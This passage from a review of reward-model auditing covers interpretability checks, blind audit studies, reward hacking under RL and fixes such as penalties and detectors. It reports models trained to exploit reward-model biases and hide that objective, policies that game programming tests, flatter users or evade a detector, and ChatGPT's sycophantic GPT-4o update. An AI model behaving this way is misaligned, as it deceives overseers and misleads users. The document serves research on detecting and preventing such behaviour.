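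Several of the names given to features held up. One feature was active on the word "know" after "I don't", and removing it raised a response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features concerned thanks and admissions of error. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. So did telling the user that they were right and the assistant was wrong, which a policy could easily learn to do.

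Some features were active on the names of films and famous people, but Riggs couldn't change the reward by using such names. Riggs later suspected that these features responded to items in a list. If so, the subject the top examples shared had little to do with what the features detected.

Even the feature names that held up explained only part of the reward. For instance, the model scored a made-up web address below an irrelevant fact about Paris, and removing the five strongest features for web addresses did not eliminate the difference.

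### Whether reading the responses would have been enough

A commenter on the post asked whether the autoencoder was any better than just looking at the responses the model scores highly. An auditor could notice that these responses are often long or contain thanks, then test the pattern by editing a response. The commenter said that people at AI labs already worked this way.

Riggs replied that features also help check the edit itself. Someone who shortens a response may remove its final punctuation mark without noticing, and a list of the changed features could reveal this. But Riggs had low expectations that the current method would find unknown flaws across a whole dataset.

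Nobody in the discussion ran the comparison. Wang and colleagues have since searched Skywork-V2 for flaws and found some by reading scored responses, without looking inside the model, so this method can reveal a good deal. Their search doesn't show whether examining the model's features would have revealed more.

Another commenter, nostalgebraist, searched the training data for two of the phrases. In 940 pairs, "https://" appeared only in the rejected response, and in 199 it appeared only in the preferred one. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165. A text search could have uncovered both preferences without an autoencoder, but only if someone had thought to search for those phrases. Here, the phrases came from the autoencoder's features.

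The same commenter wondered whether the test texts were too unusual to show how the model scores ordinary responses. Riggs agreed that the text with thanks probably was, because the assistant in the training data apparently never used that phrase. The edits showed that the phrase affects the score, but not that the model had learned a general preference for politeness.

### Repeating the reading on other examples

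Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on several datasets, which is especially important for preferences because they can reverse from one dataset to another. Movva, Milli and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on seven preference datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025). Reddit users preferred jokes and informal language, while raters in Anthropic-HH and another dataset, PRISM, disliked them. Anthropic-HH raters preferred responses that deflected unethical requests, but on LMArena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points.

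A reward model trained on a mixture of such data could learn different preferences for different kinds of prompt. A description that fails on a second dataset may still be true of the first, so the auditor should look for the condition that distinguishes the two datasets. For example, Skywork-V2's preference for triple spaces depended on the topic.

It also helps to read a fresh sample from the same dataset. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) used language models to describe about 250 features from each of two models and to score how well the descriptions fit. They then repeated the process with new examples from the same dataset. On three of their four measures, the ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another no more than expected by chance. The average score didn't reveal this problem because it stayed fairly stable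 between draws.

The scores also changed when the team used different datasets. The team cautions that some of this change may reflect real specialization of features in one kind of text. But the scores also agreed poorly between two general collections of web text, which specialization can't easily explain.

Examples from the middle of the range help too. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that automated descriptions of a feature were significantly better when they were based on examples from its whole range of activations instead of only the top ones. An auditor could rank the responses to each prompt by reward, divide the ranking into fifths, and read some responses from each. If the reward model rewards apologies in general, they should become more common with each higher fifth. If they are common only at the very top, they may belong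 to one cluster of similar responses, or to the large errors that collect there.

Artificial examples need the same comparison. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) retell a case of a neuron that responds to images of random static. A program searching for the neuron's ideal input might produce a plain gray square, which looks nothing like the static. They recommend showing where an example falls in the full distribution. This would also help an auditor interpret the odd strings that a search for high reward produces.

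### Random controls and predictions

An auditor could adapt the BERT study's control by choosing random weights v and ranking the same responses by v · h. Some of these random directions may correlate with the reward, so the auditor should discard them. Readers would then see the top ten responses along a remaining direction, the top ten by reward and ten random responses, without knowing which set is which. If readers find patterns as often in the top ten along random directions as in the top ten by reward, a pattern in the high-scoring responses is weak evidence of what the model rewards.

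Movva and colleagues used a similar control when they compared their feature descriptions with raters' written reasons for their choices. A language model judged that 60.4% of the reasons matched at least one of the four features active on that pair, but 33.3% matched at least one of four randomly chosen features that were not active. Broad descriptions can fit many reasons by chance, so the first figure alone would greatly overstate the support for the descriptions.

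Testing whether a description predicts unseen examples is stricter than asking whether it sounds right. Korznikov and colleagues took 200 features from each autoencoder and had GPT-4o-mini describe each one from up to 15 top examples. A separate copy of the model then used the description to predict which of 100 other text sequences activated the feature. Half of the sequences activated it. Accuracy averaged 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder and 0.88 for one whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values.

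That second autoencoder had still learned when each feature should activate. When the team fixed the activation patterns at random instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. This version is closer to the random directions in BERT. Testing predictions revealed its randomness, which the annotators in the BERT study had not detected by looking for patterns. A high score is therefore some evidence that a description fits when a feature is active, but not that training found a meaningful direction.

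Passing a prediction test can also be weak evidence for a feature's name if the standard is low. Movva and colleagues named each feature from five pairs, then had a language model judge which response in each of 300 other pairs showed more of the named attribute. They kept a name if these judgments correlated significantly with the feature's activation, after correcting for the number of features tested. With 32 features per dataset, a correlation of about 0.18 would be enough, so a name could pass even if the judgments explained only about 3% of the variation in the activation. They treat the names as a starting point and advise reading examples with a range of activations.

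For a reward model, the auditor can write down the description first, then use it to predict which of two new responses to the same prompt will score higher. On 100 pairs, accuracy between about 40% and 60% could be due to chance. Accuracy of 65% would suggest a real but limited pattern, even if all ten of the original top examples fit the description. The attribute might still only correlate with what the model rewards, which the auditor can test with pairs of responses edited to differ only in that attribute.

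## Can people find a flaw they have not been told about?

A prediction test can show that a description of what a model rewards is wrong, but someone still has to think of the right one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran an early controlled test of whether people can do this, reported in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers to depend on an irrelevant feature, showed people explanations of the classifiers' decisions, and told only some of the people what might be wrong.

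### Planting a flaw in an image classifier

The team used hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted a flaw by adding a small tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. If every pre-puberty hand X-ray carries a hospital's tag, for example, a classifier can learn to identify that class by the tag instead of the bones.

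To confirm that a classifier had learned this, they added the signal to images the classifier had placed in other classes. They called the classifier flawed if more than 85% of those images moved to the class with the signal, and normal if no signal caused more than 10% to move.

The study tested three kinds of explanation. Heat maps mark the pixels that most affected a decision. Concept scores measure how strongly the prediction of a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. Training-example rankings order the training images by how much they influenced the result for a given image.

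Three measures show whether an explanation would help. The table uses the tag as its example.

| Measure | Explanations compared | What high similarity means |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The flawed model's explanation of a tagged image, and an ideal one that points only to the tag | The explanation exposes the flaw |
| Unknown signal | The flawed and normal models' explanations of an untagged image | Nothing alerts the auditor |
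| False alarm | The flawed and normal models' explanations of a tagged image | A normal model looks flawed |

The team measured heat-map similarity on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. On hand X-rays, four heat-map methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for a known tag but 0.13 to 0.21 for a known blur. The methods also scored 0.51 to 0.68 on the false-alarm measure for the tag, because their maps often highlighted the tag even when the model did not use it.

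On untagged images, three of the four methods produced maps that were only weakly similar between the two models, so the flaw did change the maps. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that heat maps don't reveal an unknown tag. Their conclusion is reasonable because an auditor normally has no flawless copy of the model to compare with, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

### What ranked training examples revealed

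When the team chose a test image containing the planted signal, the flawed model's top-ranked training images contained that signal more often than the normal model's did. This held for the tag, the stripes and even the blur. An auditor who suspected the tag could therefore pick a tagged X-ray and see many tagged images at the top of the ranking.

An auditor who didn't suspect the flaw could take the same list as evidence that the model is sound. A common check on such rankings is the share of top images that belong to the test image's own class, since a model that has learned the right features should rely on similar cases. In the flawed models this share went up, because the tagged images all came from one class. Adebayo and colleagues warn that the check could therefore give false confidence.

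On images without the signal, the flawed and normal models did not differ significantly in their class shares. They didn't differ significantly on the false-alarm measure either, which by the team's definition is a bad sign. But the paper reports only the outcomes of these tests, and a non-significant result doesn't show that two rankings are alike. The team also computed influence on a simpler model trained to imitate each classifier. The simpler model's outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the original's, so some evidence of the flaw may have been lost.

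### What 200 participants decided

The team then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The team told some participants, chosen at random, that the model might rely on spurious signals. Participants saw one of the three kinds of explanation or, as a control, only the model's predictions. These are the median ratings.

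| Shown to participants | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Flawed model, not told | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

None of the groups that hadn't been told about the flaw conclusively rejected the flawed model. Among the groups that had been told, only the one with concept scores did, with a median of 2. Concept scoring requires someone to name the suspected concept in advance, so it probably gave these participants the most direct evidence.

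With ranked training examples, the median was 3 in all four conditions. Participants who saw these examples without being told about the flaw rated both the flawed model and the normal model significantly lower than the control group did. The examples seem to have made people more doubtful in general, without helping them tell a good model from a bad one.

The other two methods did somewhat better than the paper's summary suggests. Participants who saw heat maps or concept scores and had not been told about the flaw gave the normal model a median rating of 4 and the flawed model a median of 3, so some of them may have noticed that something was wrong. But a rating of 3 is neutral and would not stop a deployment. The medians are also rough, since the control group that was told about the flaw rated the flawed model above the normal one despite seeing only predictions.

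### How far the result applies to reward models

The clearest lesson for an auditor of reward models is that the choice of examples matters. Tracing an output to its training data can expose a flaw only if the output shows it, and validation sets have the same limit.

Reading extreme-scoring examples partly avoids this problem, because rewarded attributes are more common among high-scoring responses. Suppose that 1% of responses have an attribute that raises the score by one standard deviation, and that scores are otherwise normally distributed. If an auditor reads the best of 100 responses to each of 20 prompts, about 8% of the responses they read will have the attribute. They will therefore see it about 1.6 times on average, compared with 0.2 times in 20 random responses. The auditor could notice the attribute, but one or two cases among 20 hardly look like a pattern.

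Other differences make it hard to predict how people would do with a reward model. About half of the participants had little or no familiarity with machine learning, and only 51 of the 200 were machine learning researchers or practitioners, so a professional auditor might do better. But the planted signals controlled the classifiers' decisions almost completely, while a typical spurious preference in a reward model shifts the score by a point or so and competes with many legitimate influences. The explanation methods are also older, and participants rated a model's fitness for use instead of naming its flaw, so someone could give a low rating for the wrong reason or identify the flaw and consider it harmless.

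### A blind audit of a language model

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave experts a harder problem. They trained a language model to exploit supposed biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

The teams audited a policy, not a reward model, and the biases were fictional. According to Kocher and colleagues, training gave the model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that they rate recipes higher for including chocolate. The teams were looking for the objective that connected these habits.

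*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without this access failed. Because only one team lacked access, its failure could also be due to its members' skill or luck.

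Training data would probably help less in an audit of a reward model. The data in this exercise included invented documents that described the biases in plain language, so a team could find the flaw by searching for the right words. Preference data contains only people's choices, so an auditor has to infer the reasons for them.

In Anthropic's later *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents attempted the same exercise, and a single agent succeeded 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The most useful tools were interpretability tools, which examine the model's internal activity, and a search of the training data by meaning. The developers had used this exercise while building the agent, so these rates may be higher than it would achieve on an unfamiliar model.

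### Black-box methods in the open replication

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. They tested several black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, but didn't repeat the exercise with human teams.

In one method, an AI interviewer tried to get the model to reveal its objective over several turns. In another, the team had the model write the user's next message instead of its own. In a third, the model completed a passage describing an assistant's strange behavior. All three methods revealed the objective before the model was trained to hide it, but almost never afterward.

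Marks and colleagues found that having the model write the user's message revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete a passage did so in 11.4%. The replication drew 100 samples with each method. If the true rate for user messages were 1.2%, there would be a 30% chance of seeing no successes in 100 samples, so only the result for completed passages clearly differs from the original.

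The model's odd habits were often visible in its responses, but these tests counted only what it revealed about reward models. In one printed conversation, the model explains photosynthesis, gives an efficiency as both 3.5% and odds of 1:28, and then recommends documentaries. The interviewer asks about both oddities. It may have had a list of the biases, as some interviewers did, but a careful reader could have noticed the same things without one. Reading a reward model's top responses is more like spotting these oddities than like questioning the model, because a reward model only returns a score and can't answer questions.

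The team also found a sparse-autoencoder feature that was active where the model applied its biases, for example on film recommendations and needless decimal places. But they already knew what they were looking for, and the same feature was active on chemistry terms and other technical text in the original Llama model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a report on a similar exercise, cautions that a method's success after the answer is known is weak evidence that it would have worked without that knowledge.

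### When an auditor has the evidence and misses the flaw

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI agent 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. The agent could make ten guesses per investigation. Using only ordinary chat, it identified the behavior 35.5% of the time. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second model write varied passages for the target model to complete. The agent had no access to training data, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier exercise, where that data was important.

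The agent often guessed wrong even when it had useful evidence. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. When a sparse autoencoder showed the agent features related to competitive programming, the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, conversation summaries directly described a model's growing enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. Adebayo and colleagues' participants may have had the same difficulty, since a row of tagged images is useful only to someone who realizes that the tag matters.

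AI auditors did much better when they knew what kinds of flaw to look for. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (November 2026), Liu and Yang tested GPT-6 Astra on models that predict a stroke patient's risk of death or dependency from 25 medical variables. Like reward models, these models return a single number for each input. The researchers planted one flaw in each of 24 models and left 8 unaltered. The auditor could submit any patient data but could see only the predictions.

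It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Most of the flaws shifted the prediction by 1 point of log-odds. Differences between Bradley-Terry scores are also in log-odds, so these flaws were about as large as Skywork-V2's preference for triple spacing on political questions. But the instructions named the three kinds of problem to report, and searching 25 defined variables is far easier than searching all the ways two responses can differ.

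The auditor also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on the unaltered models. Across all the models, 60% of the checkable reports failed the check. Most of those described real but very small effects, and 15% of all checkable reports described something Liu and Yang couldn't find in the model. A planted flaw nearly always came first in the auditor's list, but in the unaltered models the first item was more often unfounded (11 runs) than confirmed (6 runs), so a flaw's position in the list didn't show whether it was real.

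### An experiment nobody seems to have run

As of late 2026, there appears to be no published study in which people looked for an undisclosed, planted flaw by reading a reward model's examples. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with planted biases, but a language model read the examples instead of people.

Other studies have no known answer to check their findings against. He and colleagues derived their six suspected biases from just 50 response pairs, without planting any. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text data, found familiar length and formatting patterns in RewardBench 2 without being told to look for them, but it examined the benchmark's labels, not a reward model's scores. Movva and colleagues had three outside researchers rate 47 of their descriptions of human preferences, and the researchers found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful. This shows that the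 descriptions made sense to experts, but not that they were complete or correct.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) planted meaningless tokens in preference data. A blind audit correctly classified the criteria based on these tokens as incidental and two genuine criteria as matters of quality, but it only judged criteria that already existed. The nearest study with human participants, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), asked people to choose between reward functions. Most (73%) liked having visual examples alongside a numerical score, but this doesn't show that they could use the examples to find a flaw.

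To fill this gap, researchers could train a set of reward models on the same preference data and plant a different flaw in each by reversing some labels, as Min and colleagues did. They would then use edited pairs to confirm that each model had learned its flaw and to measure how strongly. The flaws should vary in size, in how often they appear among the candidate responses, and in how easy they are to see. For example, a fixed closing phrase is easier to notice than a subtly false detail. Some models should have no planted flaw.

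Each reader would audit one model. Some would see the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, some would see the training examples nearest to those responses, and some would see random responses with their scores. A control group would see random responses without scores, to show how often people guess a flaw from general knowledge. Half of each group would know what kinds of flaw to look for. Readers would write down their suspicions and how confident they were, then repeat the task with a tool for editing responses and rescoring them.

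Judges who didn't know which model a reader had seen would decide whether any of the reader's suspicions matched the planted flaw. The other suspicions would also need checking, because a reward model can have flaws that nobody planted. The researchers could test each of these suspicions with edited pairs on both the altered model and a copy trained on the original labels. A suspicion that wasn't confirmed on either model would count as a false alarm.

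The experiment would need about 40 readers per group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 60% success rate. It would also need many different flaws. In Liu and Yang's test, the three runs on each flawed model either all succeeded or all failed, so repeating an audit of the same model added almost no information.

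## Do audits before training catch what a policy later exploits?

Training changes what a policy writes, so an auditor could find every reward model flaw that samples from before training reveal and still miss the ones the policy later exploits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that accuracy on preference data has the same limit, because the reward model may be much less accurate on the new responses.

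The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how large this change can be. Suppose one response in 10,000 contains a certain phrase, and the phrase adds 3 points to any response's score. An auditor who reads 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of never seeing the phrase. Training multiplies the odds of the phrase by exp(3/β), where β is the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

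| β | Share of responses with the phrase after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 4% |
| 0.3 | 69% |

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to this risk. *RewardBench 2* lists eight strong reward models whose benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5. The policies trained on them scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best policy came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* also found only a weak correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, therefore advises developers to keep checking examples with extreme rewards during training.

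### When the drift penalty fails

Developers use the KL penalty to keep the policy close to responses that the reward model scores accurately. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail completely if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite average. In that case, for any target reward and any limit on drift from the starting model, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

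They build such a policy by picking a high threshold t and raising the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t, for some constant c. These responses add at least about c to the average reward. As t rises, their total probability falls, and the KL divergence shrinks toward zero.

For example, suppose that a response scores above t with probability 1/t³, and set c to 1.

| Threshold | Responses above it, before | Responses above it, after | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
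|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1.34 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1.48 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1.50 | 0.01 |

If quality is light-tailed, such a small drift can barely change average quality, so nearly all of the gain is error. In the last row, an auditor could read a million of the starting model's responses and almost certainly see none of the responses that produce the gain.

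The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both keep growing, which could still improve quality. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without bound as developers relax the penalty.

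The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed, yet Gao and colleagues had seen quality fall under heavy optimization. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the assumption that errors are independent of quality fails, because the features that produce large errors also tend to make responses worse. A policy can therefore exploit a reward model even when its errors are light-tailed.

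### Writing penalties while the policy trains

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) observed this in two tasks in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. In one, the policy wrote a counselor's next reply to a patient, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' judgments. In the other, the policy wrote short stories, and the reward model was trained on people's preferences between stories.

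Their method, Dynalize, looks for exploits during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses, each marked as scoring above or below the average for its prompt. It looks for faults that the reward model seems to favor and can add one to a list of penalties. A smaller model then checks every new response against the list:

training reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

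A penalty stays on the list until no sampled response triggers it.

The team trained each policy for 200 steps, with and without the penalties. They measured quality with two outside benchmarks. MindEval rates simulated counseling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing rates stories from 0 to 100.

| Training | MindEval, best | MindEval, step 200 | Stories, best | Stories, step 200 |
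|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When the policy was trained with the reward model alone, the reward model's score kept rising in both tasks while the benchmark score peaked and then fell. With the penalties, the benchmark scores stayed close to their best values, but the reward model's score ended lower, at 0.92 instead of 1.00 for counseling and 10.93 instead of 12.19 for stories. A developer who watched only the reward model's score would have picked the worse policy in both tasks.

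The language model GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the MindEval conversations, which could have favored Dynalize. When two other models rated the same conversations, Dynalize's advantage at the end of training was at least as large. But all three judges are language models, and ratings from clinicians would be stronger evidence.

### What the policies exploited

The counseling run produced 20 penalties. The first, at step 5, was for telling patients what they had realized before they had said so. Later ones were for asking several questions at once, explaining the science behind a simple exercise, and offering a menu of options. The story run produced 15 penalties, including ones for stakes that grow to a cosmic scale, sentimental epilogues, and opponents who change their minds after one short speech.

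Without penalties, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The habits also spread to the policy's private reasoning, which the reward model didn't score. The share of reasoning texts that named the Reddit forum where the story prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

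Many of these habits are harmless in a single response. A judge comparing edited pairs would probably see no flaw in one reply that begins with "Okay". The problem is how often the policy does it, which an auditor can't see by reading one response at a time. About half of the total decline across MindEval's five criteria came from its criterion for natural, unrepetitive language. The score for clinical accuracy fell much less, from 3.66 to 3.54.

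### Retraining the reward model on the exploits

If the problem is a set of known flaws, developers could correct the reward model and start again. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counseling. They paired responses that triggered no penalties with responses to the same prompt that triggered at least one, and added about 15,000 such pairs to the original 30,000.

The new reward model had a test accuracy of 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the old one. When the team trained a policy on it, the MindEval score rose and then fell again while the reward kept rising. Running Dynalize with the new reward model produced 15 penalties, which the team describes as mostly different from the original 20.

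| Behavior | On the original list | On the list after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Several questions at once | Yes | Yes |
| Repeating the patient's words at length | Yes | Yes |
| Lecturing on the reasons for a suggestion | Yes | Yes |
| Filler such as "Okay, so" | Yes | No |
| Dashes between nearly all clauses | Yes | No |
| Curt sign-offs such as "Night." | No | Yes |
| Asking how an exercise felt before the patient has tried it | No | Yes |
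| Abstract questions about inner experience | No | Yes |

Five of the 15 new entries clearly repeat behaviors from the original list, and several others come close, so the overlap is larger than "mostly different" suggests. Retraining therefore didn't eliminate some of the behaviors it targeted, although they may have become rarer, since the lists don't give frequencies. The curt sign-offs may be an overcorrection, because many of the original penalties were for wordiness.

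The way the team chose the new pairs may also have preserved other flaws. Each preferred response had to score in the top quarter according to the original reward model, so the new model learned to match the old one's ratings on everything not on the list.

Although one attempt at retraining failed, retraining did help in a simulation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of training a policy and retraining the reward model, with a gold-standard reward model in place of people. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and overoptimization never disappeared.

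### Using a reward model to find its own mistakes

Developers can also search for exploits before any policy has found them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, ACL 2026) describes REFORM, a method that uses the reward model to guide the search.

To find good responses that the reward model underrates, REFORM starts with a policy that has learned to write preferred responses. At each step it considers only this policy's most likely tokens and favors those that lower the reward. The result should still be a good response, but with a low score. To find bad responses that the reward model overrates, REFORM trains a second policy on reversed labels and steers it toward high rewards.

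Pathmanathan and Huang applied this to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which they expected to influence the reward model most. They kept the new responses that the reward model ranked wrongly against the other response in the pair, then retrained the model with these responses correctly labeled. The added responses increased the training data by about 10%.

They tested the retrained models on responses altered by padding them, repeating or misspelling harmful words, or putting those words in capitals. The retrained models were 35% to 45% more robust on average. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. Each test set had 512 pairs, so the drops amount to 3 and 9 pairs and could be due to chance.

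The search needs no list of suspected attributes, which is an advantage over most edited pairs. But it finds examples of failures without explaining them, so someone still has to work out what they have in common. Pathmanathan and Huang say that it can't find every failure. Policies trained on the new reward model wrote less harmful text according to an LLM judge, but the team stopped reinforcement learning early, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reward model would have held up in a long training run like Baldo and colleagues'.

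Two related papers report similar gains. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) searches for poor responses that score highly by looking for responses on which a group of reward models disagree. Training reward models on these responses made reinforcement learning more stable but took about three times the usual computation. The search can miss a response that every reward model in the group overrates. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), policies trained on hardened reward models stayed closer to the starting model. An LLM judge also preferred their responses slightly more often (46.5% to 42.5% in one comparison).

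### Training a detector against a policy that cheats

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a separate detector. The detector, a small network called the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal state and estimates the probability that a response got its score without exploiting the reward model. The Auditor and a language model called the Hacker train against each other, with the Hacker learning to write responses that score highly without being detected.

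The team then freezes the Auditor and uses it while training the real policy:

adjusted reward = reward × (Auditor's probability)^γ

Genuine responses received an average probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21, even though their rewards were almost equal. With γ set to 2, a response with a probability of 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with a probability of 0.21 keeps 4%. The formula only makes sense for positive rewards, because multiplying a negative reward by a number between 0 and 1 raises it. Developers who use ordinary preference scores, which have no natural zero, would have to rescale them first.

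Beigi and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the Hacker's responses to see whether the detector added anything. The results below are for policies based on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Policy | Sycophantic answers | Average length (tokens) | Programs that game the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Retrained reward model | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
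| Original reward model with the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The Auditor also preserved more of the benefits of training. On the sycophancy task, the policy's helpfulness score was 78.6 with the Auditor and 70.4 with the retrained reward model, compared with 79.2 for ordinary training.

These are good results, but the Auditor was trained on the same kinds of cheating that the team tested. An Auditor trained on sycophancy detected padding fairly well, and vice versa, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. When only the training task or only the test task was code, the AUC fell to between 0.55 and 0.62, not far above chance. At the chosen settings, the Auditor wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of genuine responses and missed 5% to 9% of exploits. The method also requires access to the reward model's internal state, and it doesn't update the Auditor if the policy finds a new exploit.

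### Biases that survive correction

Developers of public reward models have known about some flaws for years and have tried to remove them. *One Bias After Another*, presented at ICML 2026, tested how well these efforts had worked in five models: Skywork-V2, two models from the same series that were smaller or built on a different base model, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one from OpenAssistant. All five still had biases involving length, confidence and sycophancy.

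The sycophancy test used only questions that the reward model answered correctly on its own. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models switched to it 24% to 63% of the time, with Skywork-V2 at 31%. The test was stricter than usual because a wrong suggestion is no good reason to change a correct answer.

The paper also identified two new biases. The reward models favored answers in certain positions in a list, with differences of 2% to 28% between positions. They also tended to reward or penalize text that resembled a particular language model's writing. That effect was small on average, but for individual language models it could account for 4% to 16% of the variation in how responses ranked.

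The team then tried a simple correction. They took the reward model's final hidden states for responses with and without an attribute, such as padding, and used the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, as a direction p. They then removed that direction from each hidden state h:

corrected h = h − (p · h) p

If the output layer is a weighted sum with weights w, this is the same as subtracting (p · h)(w · p) from the score. It requires no retraining.

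| Bias | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|
| Length | Much smaller |
| Penalty for admitting uncertainty | Smaller in all five models |
| Position in a list | Smaller in three models |
| Sycophancy | No improvement without a cost elsewhere |
| Resemblance to a model's style | Classed as too complex for this method |

Correcting for sycophancy made the models less likely to agree with right suggestions as well as wrong ones. The user's opinion is useful information when the user is correct, so removing it can do harm. Even the corrections that worked could remove something useful. In one test, the team measured the correlation between the level of stated confidence a reward model preferred and whether it had chosen the correct answer. The full correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-V2.

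The length correction still worked when the team used the reward models to pick the best of 64 responses. On math problems, the average correlation between reward and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nobody trained a policy on the corrected models, so the experiments don't show whether a policy would have learned another way to raise its score.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

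When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, it had to choose between relying on quantitative results and relying on the impressions of people who had read the model's responses. It finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

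OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release. Automated tests of the model's behavior generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some staff who had spent time talking to it reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. Staff were mainly concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy, which OpenAI had no release test for.

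Managers had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good results. They gave more weight to the users' reaction and released it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and said the testers had noticed something its measurements missed. It committed to blocking future releases over behavior problems even when the evidence is only qualitative and user trials look good.

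The case supports reading outputs, but these testers read the finished policy's outputs, so it doesn't show that auditing the reward signals would have worked. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. This and other changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An auditor could have tested the new signal with flattering and neutral versions of the same answer, but would also have needed to test the combined reward to learn how much flattery it allowed.

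According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when staff traced ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to a reward signal that favored creature words. The signal was used for one personality, which produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI eventually removed the signal, but GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor.

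### The case for early audits and the case for monitoring

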